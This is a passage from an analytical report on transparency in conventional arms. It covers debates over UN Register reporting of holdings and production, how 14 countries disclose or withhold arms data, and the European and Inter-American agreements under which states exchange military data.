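Several expert groups worried that a more demanding request would make governments stop reporting to the Register. The 2000 group asked whether including holdings and production would promote greater participation. In 2003 the experts found it "unclear if and how" a request for production data would affect participation. The 2016 group was still considering whether making it easier to volunteer both kinds of data would have a positive effect, and the experts had no answer because they had never recommended trying a more demanding request.

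Past experience gives only indirect evidence of how governments would respond to a request. Publication in 1998 did not deter those that already volunteered their holdings, but a request would also go to governments that had always declined. By 2016, 54 states had declared their holdings at least once and 48 had reported production, so for each category, well over half of UN members had never reported.

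The risk is probably smaller for production than for holdings, because most states make none of the weapons in the Register's categories and could file a nil return on production.

A government that dislikes the question could also leave it blank. The 2016 group argued that because the Register is voluntary, an incomplete report on small arms is acceptable and worth more than no report. The same would be true of holdings. But under a request, a blank would show that the government had declined to answer, and its neighbours might ask why. Governments that want to keep their holdings secret without drawing attention therefore have good reason to prefer the invitation.

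### Administrative burden

Some governments find it hard to report. The 2000 group considered bureaucratic problems a major factor in Latin America's modest participation, and the 2016 group listed weak record-keeping among possible obstacles to reporting. Officials compiling a return may need figures from customs, the security forces and arms companies. Some governments cannot establish what was delivered, so they instead report the export licences they issued.

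In response, the groups recommended simpler nil returns, workshops and a named contact in each government. They also asked for translations of the online tool, which in 2016 was available only in English. They criticized the UN for giving the Register too few resources. The Register had three full-time staff posts in 1994, and the 2003 group reported a steady decline in support since 1998.

All this concerns transfers, and the burden of reporting is a poor reason to treat holdings and production differently from transfers. A defence ministry that buys tanks from a domestic factory can count them from the contract and delivery record, without customs data. Counting an entire arsenal takes more work, especially the first time, but an army needs an inventory anyway. A ministry that already reports its transfers also has some practice applying the UN's definitions.

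### Why small arms moved ahead

An item can move from the optional part of the Register to something close to a full request, as small arms and light weapons did. In 2003 the experts noted that interested states could volunteer data on transfers of these weapons, and the 2006 group added an optional form. In 2016 the experts recommended the "seven plus one" formula, under which the Secretary-General would appeal to all members to report such transfers alongside the seven categories, on a separate form and for a trial period. UNODA's current description of the Register lists small arms with the seven categories among the transfers that states "are requested" to report each year. It still lists holdings and production as additional information that states "may" provide.

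The idea met considerable resistance. Some members of the 2016 group wanted to wait for the results of a questionnaire, since so few governments had sent in their views. Others replied that expert groups had been discussing the subject for 16 years. Opponents also argued that the seven categories cover weapons indispensable to offensive operations, and that other bodies referred to them, including for arms embargoes. Supporters answered that the Register's purpose is to identify excessive accumulations of arms of any type, and that the Security Council had used the definitions in only two embargoes. Some also worried that fewer states would be able to file nil returns, because many small states that never buy tanks do buy rifles.

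The trial let the group act without settling these disputes. Supporters of an eighth category got a regular request for data and a promise that the next group would look at the results, while opponents kept the seven categories intact.

Small arms also had a constituency among African and Latin American governments, which regarded the diversion of these weapons to criminals and armed groups as a serious threat to their own security. The UN had adopted a programme of action against the illicit trade in 2001. The request also seemed likely to make the Register more relevant in the regions where participation was lowest. The reports show no comparable group of states pressing for declarations of holdings.

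Many governments already had figures on small arms transfers ready because they had compiled them for other agreements. OSCE members had exchanged such data since 2002, and parties to the Arms Trade Treaty sent in their first annual reports, which include small arms, in 2016. But OSCE members had also agreed in 1994 to exchange data on their military holdings every year, and that did not lead the expert groups to recommend a similar request for all UN members.

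Governments were not much keener to report small arms transfers than their own holdings, so keenness does not explain why small arms won either. Between 2012 and 2015, an average of 30 governments a year volunteered data on small arms transfers. Judging by the percentages in the United Nations report, between 20 and 25 a year declared their holdings. About ten a year reported production, down from 21 a year in 2008–2011.

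Small arms reports differ most clearly from declarations of holdings in how little they reveal. A state that reports importing 5,000 rifles discloses an addition to its stock but not the stock's size, and the exporter may report the same shipment anyway. The 2016 group associated these weapons mainly with civil wars, internal conflicts and armed violence, so the figures are also less likely to give one of two rival armies an advantage. A declaration of holdings gives a potential enemy the total number of tanks, aircraft and ships it might have to fight, which no other government's report would have revealed.

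National production is a flow, like a small arms transfer, but it has no foreign partner who might report it. African and Latin American states could ask for small arms data without singling out one another's arsenals. A request for production data would fall mainly on the minority of states with arms industries. These states are well placed to resist it, since the most powerful of them have repeatedly had seats in the groups that review the register.

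### The 2025 review and resolution 80/28

The 2019 group supported holding producers to the same standard of transparency as importers, but production did not become a requested item. Resolution 77/69 of December 2022 kept the old invitation and called for a new group to study "the relationship between the participation in, scope of and use of the Register", as quoted on UNODA's page for the meetings. Earlier groups had left this question open. The new group met for three one-week sessions between December 2024 and May 2025, two weeks less in total than the groups of 2000 and 2003 had.

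After that review, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/28 in December 2025. The resolution now "calls upon" states in a position to do so to "voluntarily provide" figures on holdings and production. This is the same verb as for transfers, which partly addresses the complaint about unequal treatment.

The qualifications protect governments that do not want to report. "In a position to do so" covers ministries that lack the records as well as those that consider them too sensitive, and "voluntarily" makes clear that they may refuse. An importer that reports all its purchases therefore still reveals more about its arms than a producer that declines to report its holdings and national procurement.

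The new wording also treats holdings and production alike, although for years the argument for equal footing had mainly concerned production. A separate request for production data, perhaps on a trial basis as with small arms, would have addressed the fairness argument more directly and avoided the more sensitive question of holdings.

The next review takes place in 2027 and 2028, when governments will have filed two or three rounds of reports under the new wording. If more of the governments that already report transfers start reporting production or holdings too, the weakness of the old invitation was probably part of the problem. If that number stays the same, it will be harder to argue that new wording is enough.

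## What individual countries disclose and withhold

The expert groups mentioned security concerns without saying which governments had them. Comparing what a government reports to the UN with what it publishes at home can help identify them. If a state publishes its arms purchases in its budget but omits them from its UN report, it is probably not trying to keep them secret, and neglect, cost or politics would better explain the omission. If it publishes the figures nowhere, secrecy is a plausible motive.

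### Fourteen countries compared

Wezeman and colleagues made this comparison for 14 countries in their 2020 SIPRI study. They chose countries that were involved in military confrontations or were in regions where an arms build-up was especially likely to escalate tensions. They looked at each country's reports to the Register and to the UN Report on Military Expenditures, a second voluntary instrument, which the General Assembly set up in 1980. Governments reporting their spending can break it down by type of weapon, give a few headline figures or send a single total.

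| Reporting to the two UN instruments, as of 2020 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Detailed | Germany, Japan |
| Lacking in detail, or irregular | France, United States |
| Severely limited | China, India, Russia |
| None | Algeria, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, United Arab Emirates |

The last group is more mixed than its label suggests. Pakistan reported its arms transfers almost every year until 2015, and Iran reported its imports for 1998. The other five had never reported to either instrument. India, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, all in the lower two groups, were among the world's five largest arms importers in 2021–2025, according to *Asia's arms race*, an AsiaNews report on a study of arms transfers.

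The clearest evidence of neglect comes from military spending. Wezeman and colleagues looked for official figures for 169 states and found totals for 147. For 138, the documents also included a breakdown that gave some indication of arms spending. Only 30 states reported to the UN for 2018, so at least 108 governments had published a breakdown at home but sent the UN nothing.

Participation has since recovered. The United Nations (2024) counted 32 replies in its 2022 report on military spending, 59 in 2023 and 54 in 2024. The near doubling in 2023 probably came from reminders or an easier reporting process, because so many governments are unlikely to have suddenly had less to hide during a major war in Europe. In September 2022, SIPRI had published a practical guide to taking part, which may have helped.

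Still, a spending total reveals much less than a count of tanks or missiles, and governments may be careless with spending totals while guarding their weapons counts.

### Germany and Japan

Of the 14 countries, only Germany and Japan had reported their transfers, holdings and national production every year. In the United Nations report covering 2019, Germany declared 184 Leopard 1 and 640 Leopard 2 tanks, 143 Eurofighters, 93 Tornados, six submarines and nine frigates. It also listed what its forces had received from German industry that year, including 64 Puma infantry fighting vehicles and one F125 frigate. Naming the models is useful because a total of 824 tanks would not have shown that more than a fifth were of a 1960s design.

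Germany was less open about missiles. It declared 1,438 of them without naming any types, and another 3,404 portable anti-aircraft systems. It has continued to report its transfers, at least to other European governments. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Information Exchange on Conventional Arms Transfers* (2024) covers 2023.

Japan's return for 2019 was almost as detailed, but for both holdings and production of missiles it entered "Not declared" and cited "reasons of national security". Governments rarely state their reason on the form itself. Japan's is credible because it disclosed its tanks, aircraft and ships by type and withheld its missile stocks, which an army uses up in fighting.

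Other governments made different choices about what to disclose. Belgium declared 11 Harpoon and 30 Sea Sparrow missiles in the same UN report. Lithuania, which borders Russia's Kaliningrad region, declared 60 Grom and eight Stinger missiles.

Japan probably rounds the ground forces figures in its return, since nearly all of them are multiples of ten, but it counts aircraft individually. It also listed 11 American amphibious vehicles as imports and 11 of the same model under national production, so adding the two columns would probably count the same vehicles twice.

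Japan's domestic figures are consistent with its reports to the UN, at least for fighters. Its Ministry of Defense reported 329 fourth- and fifth-generation fighters in March 2024. Japan's UN return for 2019 lists 309 aircraft of the corresponding types (F-15s, F-2s and F-35As), and Japan was importing F-35As in the years between.

### The United States and France

The United States has reported its holdings and national production since the Register began, but only as totals. For 2017 it reported eight new warships from its own shipyards without saying what they were. Wezeman and colleagues found from US government sources that they ranged from a 260-tonne coastal patrol vessel to a 100,000-tonne aircraft carrier. The patrol vessel may not have belonged in the return, because it was lightly armed and the Register counts ships of under 500 tonnes only if they can launch missiles with a range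 of at least 25 kilometres or torpedoes of similar range.

The United States still reports its holdings without naming types. The US Mission to the OSCE's *Report of international conventional arms transfers* (2025) contains the American return for 2023, on the UN's form. It lists holdings of 4,114 tanks, 3,612 combat aircraft, 291 warships and 55,637 missiles. Procurement again includes eight unnamed warships, as well as 2,658 missiles. The export pages give both type and recipient, with entries such as 30 M1A1 tanks for Poland and five F-35As for Japan.

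The United States most likely omits these details because it sees little to gain from a fuller return. Secrecy is a poor explanation for most of the omissions, since the Pentagon publishes the exact number of each major weapon for which it has requested money, and the US Navy lists its ships online with their commissioning dates. An analyst could easily identify the eight warships. A fuller return would also take little extra work. Officials could not simply copy the numbers from budget requests, which come well before deliveries, but they must already have a list of deliveries in order to report the total. The United States also stopped reporting its military spending to the UN after its return for 2015, even though its budget remained public.

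Missiles may be an exception. The American total combines shoulder-fired weapons with much larger missiles, so it gives very little indication of how many of each kind remain in storage. Published requests for new missiles do not show this either, because they omit the existing stock and the number fired. Reporting only a total could therefore be a way to keep the size of each stock secret while still completing the form.

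France has reported less regularly. It did not report to the Register for 2018, although it reported that year's transfers to the OSCE and under the Arms Trade Treaty. It named the weapons it transferred in 2016 but not those it transferred in 2017. Its return for 2019, as it appears in the United Nations report, covers exports of major weapons and trade in small arms, but not holdings or national production. The return describes the 20 fighters France delivered to Qatar only as "combat aircraft" and lists every export of small arms twice, apparently by mistake.

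According to Wezeman and colleagues, most of what France leaves out about its own purchases is available in documents such as the French Senate's budget papers. A government trying to protect particular information would probably leave out the same items each year. France's omissions vary, which suggests that the report to the UN is a low priority for whoever compiles it. France has been more consistent when declaring its holdings, generally giving details for land systems and aircraft but not for ships and missiles, possibly for security reasons.

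### India and Pakistan

India has reported its arms imports for most years but has never declared its holdings or national production. This leaves a large gap in the record because India assembles many foreign weapons at home from kits or builds them under licence. For example, between 2002 and 2018 it acquired about 252 Su-30MKI combat aircraft from Russia, which became the backbone of its air force. India reported importing only 72 of them, and Russia reported exporting only 52.

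The other 180 or so are missing from India's returns, probably because Indian factories assembled or partly built them. India did not count them as imports, and it did not report production. Neither government was hiding the aircraft, and Wezeman and colleagues could establish their numbers from open sources. India regularly publishes fairly detailed information on its arms purchases, and its budget papers include procurement spending. Even so, it had sent the UN no spending report for any year after 2014.

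India publishes information about its arms purchases, so the fact that it doesn't report them to the UN doesn't look like secrecy. Administrative effort may partly explain it. The information is spread over various documents, and India issues no standard yearly overview by number and type, so an official would have to compile one for the UN.

But a government that publishes its data in scattered places may still have a security motive. It may accept a fact appearing in an annual report and still not want to give its rivals a complete official table. Withholding the table would mainly make the data harder to compile, which offers less protection against a rival with a competent intelligence service.

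Pakistan reported its transfers until 2015 but never its holdings or production. It has also moved from importing complete weapons to building them under licence, and the countries that supply the technology and parts generally do not report those exports. As a result, the Register has captured less and less of Pakistan's rearmament, even through its suppliers' reports.

Pakistan's Ministry of Defence Production publishes a yearbook with details of some of the major weapons made in the country. The comparison between home and UN reporting is less conclusive here, because Pakistan chooses what goes into the yearbook and can advertise a new tank while leaving out a weakness. The UN form covers every category, and a zero or a low number would stand out. A government can therefore publish a lot at home and still have something to hide from the UN.

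China's return for 2019 hints that Pakistan's rivalry with India affects reporting. China reported exporting missiles and missile launchers to Pakistan but left both numbers blank. In the next two lines, it reported exporting six missiles and three launchers to Djibouti, and every other export in the return also has a number. The blanks could be a clerical slip, but China was more likely protecting Pakistan by keeping the figures from India.

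### Russia and China

When Wezeman and colleagues wrote, Russia had reported its transfers every year since 1992 but had never reported holdings or production. At home, it normally published a yearly overview of the weapons delivered to its forces, by category and sometimes by system. This overview covered roughly what states enter on the UN form for national production. Russia could have copied it out with little work, so neither secrecy nor effort explains why it sent no production figures.

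Russia's overview calls for the same caution as Pakistan's yearbook, because a government can announce new weapons to impress its rivals. Russia also published its defence ministry's budget, but for part of it, outsiders could tell only that the spending was military. This evidence predates the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russia may have had stronger reasons for secrecy since then.

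China's returns to the UN are much like Russia's, but in China's case Wezeman and colleagues found no regular and comprehensive domestic publications to make up for the missing data. China's 2019 defence white paper divided spending only into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment, as its report to the UN for 2017 had done. Japan's Ministry of Defense, citing the US Defense Department, says China's announced budget leaves out foreign equipment purchases and research and development. Both ministries regard China as a military competitor and have an interest in presenting its budget as understated, but China publishes too little for outsiders to determine whether it is.

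China therefore fits the security explanation better than India or Russia does. Its territorial disputes with Japan, India and others give it a reason to hide the size and make-up of its forces. But security may not fully explain its secrecy, because governments often publish arms purchases for their own parliaments. Wezeman and colleagues describe national overviews of procurement as part of "democratic security policy making". Where no independent legislature demands the figures, a ministry may never publish them, whether or not it fears a foreign rival. If such a state discloses nothing either at home or to the UN, its system of government might be as much the reason as its security concerns.

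### Saudi Arabia and its neighbours

Saudi Arabia has never reported to either UN instrument and publishes no overview of its arms purchases. But it still imports many of its major weapons, and its suppliers disclose some of them, which distinguishes it from China even though a simple comparison would group the two together. In the return for 2023, the US Mission to the OSCE listed 20 AH-64E attack helicopters and 61 anti-ship missiles for Saudi Arabia, among other items. The French return for 2019 lists 555 armoured vehicles and 20 artillery pieces for Saudi Arabia.

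Even so, Wezeman and colleagues found that suppliers' reports include only part of what Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates acquire, and that the gaps are biggest where a country has started to assemble weapons itself. Six corvettes built in the Emirates between 2011 and 2017 with European parts do not appear in any report. Both countries have also bought advanced air and missile defences that the Register's categories do not cover. The public knows about those purchases because the seller, the US government, publishes them at home.

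Saudi Arabia also announces its total military spending each year but doesn't send the number to the UN, which would take only a few minutes. Secrecy cannot explain this omission, so it is harder to be sure what explains the others. The government may be hiding its weapons, or it may see no use in UN reporting of any kind.

Iran, the main rival of both, is stronger evidence for the security explanation. UN sanctions from 2010 barred it from importing any of the weapons the Register covers, so for the next decade there were no supplier reports to reveal its purchases. It built up its own arms industry, especially for missiles, and released no detailed information on holdings or production. Unlike Saudi Arabia, it stood to gain from not reporting. Iran did publish budget documents, but their categories were too broad to give more than a rough idea of its arms spending.

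### Israel

Israel was not one of the 14 countries. It was among the large exporters that reported their exports to the Register for 2018, but at home it published only the total value of its arms exports. The UN form asks for the recipient and the number of items, so Israel was apparently telling the UN more about its exports than it told its own public. Russia did the same. Countries can therefore report more about their exports to the UN than they publish at home, perhaps because the buyer or another government may disclose the deal anyway.

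Israel had not declared its arms holdings for 2017 by July 2018. Security is the obvious explanation, since Israel has several hostile neighbours, but Wezeman and colleagues could not confirm this from their study because they did not examine what Israel publishes about its own forces.

### Which explanation fits which case

| Explanation | Cases that fit | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Security in general | Japan's missiles; Iran's and China's holdings and production | China and Iran may also publish little because no one at home can demand it |
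| Rivalry with a particular neighbour | Missile numbers left blank for Pakistan; possibly Indian and Pakistani holdings | Finland and Lithuania border Russia and declare their holdings |
| Administrative capacity | Possibly Sudan; effort may play a part in India | Nigeria, which seems a likely case, has filed a report elsewhere |
| Low perceived value | American totals; French gaps; Russian production; Saudi spending | Missiles may be a secret within an otherwise careless return |

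Lack of capacity is the weakest of the four explanations for these countries. Nigeria has never reported to either UN instrument, but it evidently had officials who could compile the data. It filed a report on its 2018 transfers under the Arms Trade Treaty, which it let only the treaty's other members see, and its annual budget contains fairly detailed information on the weapons it plans to buy. Sudan may be a better example of lack of capacity, but its conflicts also gave it reasons for secrecy. Poor record-keeping probably matters more among the small states that SIPRI did not study.

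Some states report their holdings despite having a powerful rival. For 2019, Finland, which shares a long border with Russia and was not yet in NATO, declared 200 Leopard 2 tanks, 62 F-18 fighters and 1,641 artillery systems, but no missiles. Finland and Lithuania already shared some of this data with Russia in closed European exchanges, so they had less to lose by reporting than India or Pakistan would. A government may also want a stronger neighbour to know that it is well armed.

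Most of the domestic publications in these cases cover purchases and spending, though the US Navy's list of ships and Japan's count of fighters are exceptions. India's annual reports show what it is buying but not how many tanks it has, and Russia's overviews of deliveries likewise leave out total stocks. The evidence that governments are careless rather than secretive is therefore much stronger for national production than for holdings. India, for example, could be indifferent to reporting its purchases but determined to keep its total stocks secret.

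The comparison is also limited because SIPRI picked 14 countries where tension was high. They cannot show how common each motive is among UN members, most of which face less danger and own fewer weapons. But the selection makes the finding on national production more striking, because a security motive should be strongest in these countries, yet the United States, France, India and Russia all published information on their domestic arms purchases that they did not send to the UN.

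## Agreements under which states do exchange data on holdings

Many European governments have told their rivals far more about their arsenals than the UN has ever asked them to disclose. They did so under two agreements from the end of the Cold War, a treaty limiting heavy weapons and a set of political commitments called the Vienna Document. Both require states to declare their holdings every year and to let foreign officers visit to check. Some of these states had spent four decades preparing to fight each other, so having a rival does not by itself stop a government from declaring its holdings.

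### What the European treaty required

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited the heavy weapons that NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Twenty-two states signed it in November 1990, and it entered into force two years later. The number of parties later rose to 30, mainly because the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia broke up. The treaty text published by NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, limits each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. States had 40 months to get below these limits.

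Each alliance needed to know what the other held to tell whether it had met its ceilings, so the treaty legally required declarations. The *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, which the Federation of American Scientists has published in full, sets out the procedure. On signing, each state gave every other party its figures as of that day and had 90 days to correct them. After the treaty entered into force, each state sent new figures every 15 December, describing its forces as of the following 1 January.

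All 22 signatories of the treaty made their first declarations at the same time. This made the first declaration, which reveals the most, less risky than it is under the Register, where a government declares without knowing whether its rivals will ever follow.

A CFE declaration was far more detailed than the Register's one number per category. It broke down each category's total by type and by unit. For every brigade, regiment or independent battalion with treaty weapons, the state reported the unit's name, the coordinates of its peacetime base and the number of weapons it held. The state also listed weapons in storage depots, repair units, training schools and airfields, as well as the heavy weapons of its internal security forces.

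The breakdown by unit made the figures checkable. Inspectors can verify that a particular regiment has 31 tanks by going to its base and counting them, but to verify a national total of 340, they would have to find every tank in the country at about the same time.

States also had to report changes during the year. If a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10 percent or more, the state had five days to notify the others. It had to announce permanent changes in the organization of its forces at least 42 days in advance.

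Each December, states also reported how many weapons of each type had entered and left service over the previous 12 months. The Register does not provide a count of weapons leaving service. Treaty parties still had to separate domestic purchases from imports, but they could use the Register's transfer data to do so.

The treaty did not cover everything a state owned. Its ceilings excluded weapons that were still being manufactured, used only for research, or awaiting export, although states had to report some of these separately. It also applied only in Europe, so the United States declared the forces it stationed there but not the much larger stock at home, and the Soviet Union declared nothing east of the Urals. A state that moved a tank east across the Urals no longer had to count it, but did have to report the removal in the next yearly exchange. Governments therefore agreed to declare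 in detail the weapons that most worried their neighbours, but not their whole arsenals.

### How inspectors checked the figures

The treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* required each state to accept a yearly number of inspections in proportion to the size of its forces, measured in "objects of verification", which were usually brigades, regiments or storage sites. In the first 120 days after the treaty entered into force, other states could inspect 20 percent of a country's objects. The share fell to 10 percent a year during the three years of reductions, rose to 20 percent for another 120 days to check the results, and was 15 percent a year after that.

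In the final phase, a state with 200 objects of verification, for example, had to accept up to 30 inspections a year. About seven of these could be challenge inspections, in which the inspectors chose an area of up to 65 square kilometres that need not contain any declared site. These addressed an obvious way to cheat, keeping extra tanks at undeclared sites.

If inspectors used all 30 visits on declared units and picked them at random, a unit with false figures would have a 15 percent chance of a visit each year and a 56 percent chance over five years. One false entry could go undetected, but a government would struggle to hide a large surplus spread over dozens of units. States also could not fill the quota with visits from allies, because no state could inspect a member of its own alliance more than five times a year.

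The inspection rules gave the host state some protection. An inspection team could spend no more than 48 hours at a declared site, and the host could delay, limit or refuse access to points it designated as sensitive. The *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992), as listed in British legislation, include a right to shroud sensitive items, controls on photographing sensitive points and a restriction on making the findings public. The host could therefore let inspectors count its tanks without showing them the interiors, though inspectors still learned where the tanks were.

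In return, each party received the others' declarations and the right to verify them through inspections. The treaty also limited the forces facing each party, which no UN reporting instrument does. According to the encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty*, the treaty mainly required steep cuts in Soviet forces and had little effect on NATO's. NATO governments therefore had an unusually strong reason to open their own bases to inspection.

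### The Vienna Document

The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011 on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* is the current version of an agreement that European governments first adopted in 1990. It applies to all 57 OSCE states, including the United States, Canada and the Central Asian countries. It is politically binding but not a treaty.

Under the first chapter of the OSCE's Vienna Document, participating states exchange information on their armed forces by 15 December each year. The exchange covers part of each state's holdings and its procurement of major weapons, and only the participating governments see the information. States also exchange defence plans and military budgets, give notice of large exercises, and invite observers to some of them.

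The checks are lighter than those under the treaty. According to the OSCE, a state must accept up to three inspections of its military sites a year, however large its army. It also receives evaluation visits, in which foreign officers check a unit against what the state has declared about it.

The Vienna Document is the closer parallel to the Register because it sets no ceilings. Its members declare weapons they remain free to keep and add to, so states can exchange data on holdings outside a disarmament deal. But most of them first agreed to it in the same year as the CFE treaty, when the largest military powers in Europe were preparing to give each other the treaty's more detailed figures anyway.

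### How both exchanges weakened

Russia announced on 14 July 2007 that it would suspend its obligations under the CFE treaty, with effect 150 days later. The United States and its NATO allies kept sending Russia their own data until November 2011, almost four years after the suspension took effect. Russia completed its withdrawal on 7 November 2023. The same day, the NATO states that belonged to the treaty announced that they would suspend it.

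Russia stayed in the Vienna Document much longer but blocked efforts to update it, rejecting a modernized text that Germany and 33 other states proposed in 2019. When Russian forces gathered near Ukraine in April and again in December 2021, other governments tried to use the document's procedures for questioning unusual military activity, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*.

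The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) says that Russia suspended implementation of the document in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and withdrew permanently that March, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Accounts differ on when Russia formally refused to send data. The Arms Control Association dates the first letter of refusal to 16 January 2022 and says Russia repeated the decision in early 2023, while Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) gives 16 January 2023. The German chronology is consistent with Russia first stopping in 2022.

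By 2025 Russia had stopped citing the pandemic as its explanation. That May, the chair of the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation, which oversees these exchanges, sent Russia three letters asking why it had not supplied various data for 2024. In *Implementation of OSCE politico-military commitments*, a statement for the Russian delegation, Kravchenko (2025) said Russia had withheld the data partly because anything it sent would reach states that were not meeting their own commitments to Russia. He also claimed that Russia's opponents had passed information about Russian sites to a "third party" that used it for attacks, and that they might do the same with the declarations.

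These reasons are self-serving, since Russia had started the war that made its bases targets. But a warring state could reasonably hesitate to send a list of units and coordinates, because the list is useful for planning strikes and any of the 56 other governments in the exchange could leak it. Kravchenko said that Ukraine, too, had stopped sending its yearly data on forces, and complained that Western delegations never mentioned it. He also complained that Western states had sent some notices late or not at all, which is a much smaller failure than withholding all national data.

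Armenia and Azerbaijan, which have also fought each other, now implement the document only in part, according to the German Federal Foreign Office. In the 1990s, fighting also made parts of the Caucasus unsafe for inspectors working under the treaty.

The German ministry reported in December 2025 that states elsewhere in the OSCE area were still carrying out many Vienna Document measures. Attempts to bring Russia back have made little progress. Graef (2025) proposed that the OSCE's leadership draw up a common agenda for talks on confidence-building and arms control in 2025 and 2026. In April 2026, the Russian Delegation to the OSCE (2026) complained that the forum was "systematically" dropping arms control and the exchange of military information from its programme, and blamed Western governments. The UK Government's *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations*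 says that Britain has asked Russia in the same forum what practical steps it would take to improve transparency, and that Russia had not answered earlier questions about airspace incidents.

The Vienna Document still works, but mainly among governments that do not expect to fight each other. They have the least need of it.

### A legal duty that lapsed in the Americas

A legal duty has not been enough to make governments report under the Inter-American Convention on Transparency in Conventional Weapons Acquisitions. Its parties must give notice of home-built weapons as well as imported ones, whereas the Register makes reporting on national production optional. They must also file yearly reports on imports and exports.

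The convention has been in force since November 2002 and had 17 parties by 2020, about half of the 35 members of the Organization of American States. The United States, by far the largest military spender in the region, signed but never ratified it. Wezeman and Wezeman found no public record of any report after 2015, despite annual reminders to the parties. Some activities under the convention were still taking place in 2018, according to Wezeman and colleagues, so the parties had not formally abandoned it.

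Latin American states that stopped reporting under the convention may have notified each other privately, or considered their reports to other bodies sufficient. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar (2020), in *Reporting on Conventional Arms Transfers and Transfer Controls*, found that 74 or 75 states reported their arms transfers for each year from 2016 to 2018 to at least one of three instruments, even though participation in each had fallen. A government that drops one report may therefore not have become more secretive. But none of the three instruments requires data on national production, so a Latin American state that dropped the convention's report would have left out its domestic purchases.

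The convention required less sensitive information than the European agreements because it covered purchases but not existing stocks. It still lapsed. It provided for no inspections and set no limits that needed verifying, and the state whose forces most exceeded those of the parties had not joined, so a government that failed to report lost little.

### Public reporting on military spending

The UN Report on Military Expenditures is voluntary and public, like the Register. Participation peaked at 81 states in 2002, when governments reported their spending for 2001, and had fallen to 30 by the reports for 2018. According to UNODA's yearbook, it rose to 63 in 2023 and fell to 57 in 2024.

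Participation has also been uneven between regions. Of the 43 states that reported for 2019, 29 were in Europe and only one was in Africa. The 43 accounted for 29 percent of world military spending, because the United States, China and several other large spenders did not report. The UN sent governments a questionnaire asking why they did not report, and by 2019 it had received 13 replies. A similar questionnaire on the Register received 17 replies.

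OSCE members also share their military budgets with each other in a closed exchange, so the same governments' reporting to the OSCE and to the UN can be compared. For 2019, 49 of the 57 members shared their budgets through the OSCE. The UN received 43 reports for the same year. Judging by their regional breakdown, at most 38 came from OSCE members, so at least 11 governments sent their budget to the OSCE but not to the UN.

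The gap more likely comes from the OSCE commitment than from secrecy, which is an unlikely cause because most governments publish their military budgets at home. OSCE members have promised to send the data, they receive the other members' data, and the forum's chair writes to those who miss a deadline. Reminders alone probably aren't enough, since they didn't improve reporting under the Inter-American convention.

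### The agreements compared

| | CFE treaty | Vienna Document | Inter-American convention | UN spending report | The Register's holdings data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What states declare | Holdings by unit and location; yearly additions and removals | Part of holdings and procurement; budgets | Weapons acquired, including from home industry; exports | Military spending | Number of weapons in each category |
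| Legal duty | Yes | No, but politically binding | Yes | No | No |
| Reciprocity | Yes, on fixed dates | Yes, on a fixed date | Among the parties | None | None |
| Inspection | Up to 15% of units and sites a year | Up to three inspections a year, plus evaluation visits | None | None | None |
| Who sees the data | Other parties | Other participating states | Public reports from 2005 | The public | The public, unless the state objects |
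| Region | Atlantic to the Urals | OSCE area | Americas | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| Participation | 30 parties; Russia suspended in 2007 and left in 2023 | 57 states; Russia absent since 2022 | 17 of 35 states; no public reports found after 2015 | 81 at its peak, 30 at its lowest, 57 in 2024 | 18 of 193 states for 2018 |

A legal duty to report has not determined which agreements worked. States have declared their holdings under the Vienna Document, which imposes no such duty, while the Inter-American convention does impose one and failed to sustain even reports on purchases. The CFE treaty was also legally binding, yet Russia stopped implementing it 14 years before it stopped implementing the Vienna Document. Russia may have had more reason to leave the treaty because it limited Russia's forces as well as revealing them.

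Reciprocal exchanges have a better reporting record than the Register. Under both European agreements, a government that declares its holdings receives its neighbours' declarations in return, and one that stops declaring can expect to lose them, as Russia did in 2011. Under the Register, a government can read everyone else's figures without supplying its own.

Exchanging declarations is worth more to a state when inspectors can check them, because a rival could otherwise invent its numbers. An arms transfer can be checked by comparing the exporter's report with the importer's. No partner reports on a state's holdings, so inspections provide the check instead.

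A closed exchange also seems to help with holdings, though it made little difference to budgets. All 57 OSCE members have committed to declaring their holdings to one another, but at least 39 of them did not declare theirs to the Register for 2018. Some of the 39 may not have bothered. Others must have been willing to show foreign defence ministries what they would not publish, which is one reason to consider closed exchanges for data on AI accelerators too. But Russia's complaint about leaks shows that this protection lasts only while a government trusts the others to keep the data to themselves.

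Reciprocity, inspection and closed data occur together in both European agreements and are largely absent from the others, so we cannot tell from the table which of them makes governments declare their stocks. To separate their effects, we would need something like an exchange of holdings with reciprocity but no inspectors, or one with inspectors whose results were public.

The two European agreements are hardly separate cases either. All 30 parties to the treaty also belong to the OSCE, both agreements date from the same year, and many of the same officials ran them. *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control and Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (Pierre von Arx, 2012) describes them and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights as "complementary, mutually reinforcing". If this is right, the Vienna Document's success may have depended partly on the treaty's stronger inspections.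 That leaves, in effect, one clear case of rival states declaring their stocks, from one region and one unusual period.

### Whether good relations came first

That period suggests another explanation, which is that governments may have exchanged data because they had already stopped regarding each other as enemies. If so, the design of the agreements hardly mattered, and copying their rules would achieve little between states that are still hostile.

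NATO proposed exchanging information on the organization and location of forces at a conference in Stockholm that opened in January 1984. The Warsaw Pact objected that such exchanges could give a licence for espionage, according to the Union of International Associations' *Exchanging military data*. Six years later the Pact's members accepted a far more intrusive version, so the proposal's design can't explain why they changed their minds.

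The signatories described much the same order of events in the *Joint Declaration of Twenty Two States*, which accompanied the treaty and affirmed "the end of the era of division and confrontation" and the improvement in their relations. The encyclopedia entry on the treaty goes further and says cuts on this scale would have been "inconceivable" if the Cold War had not been close to its end.

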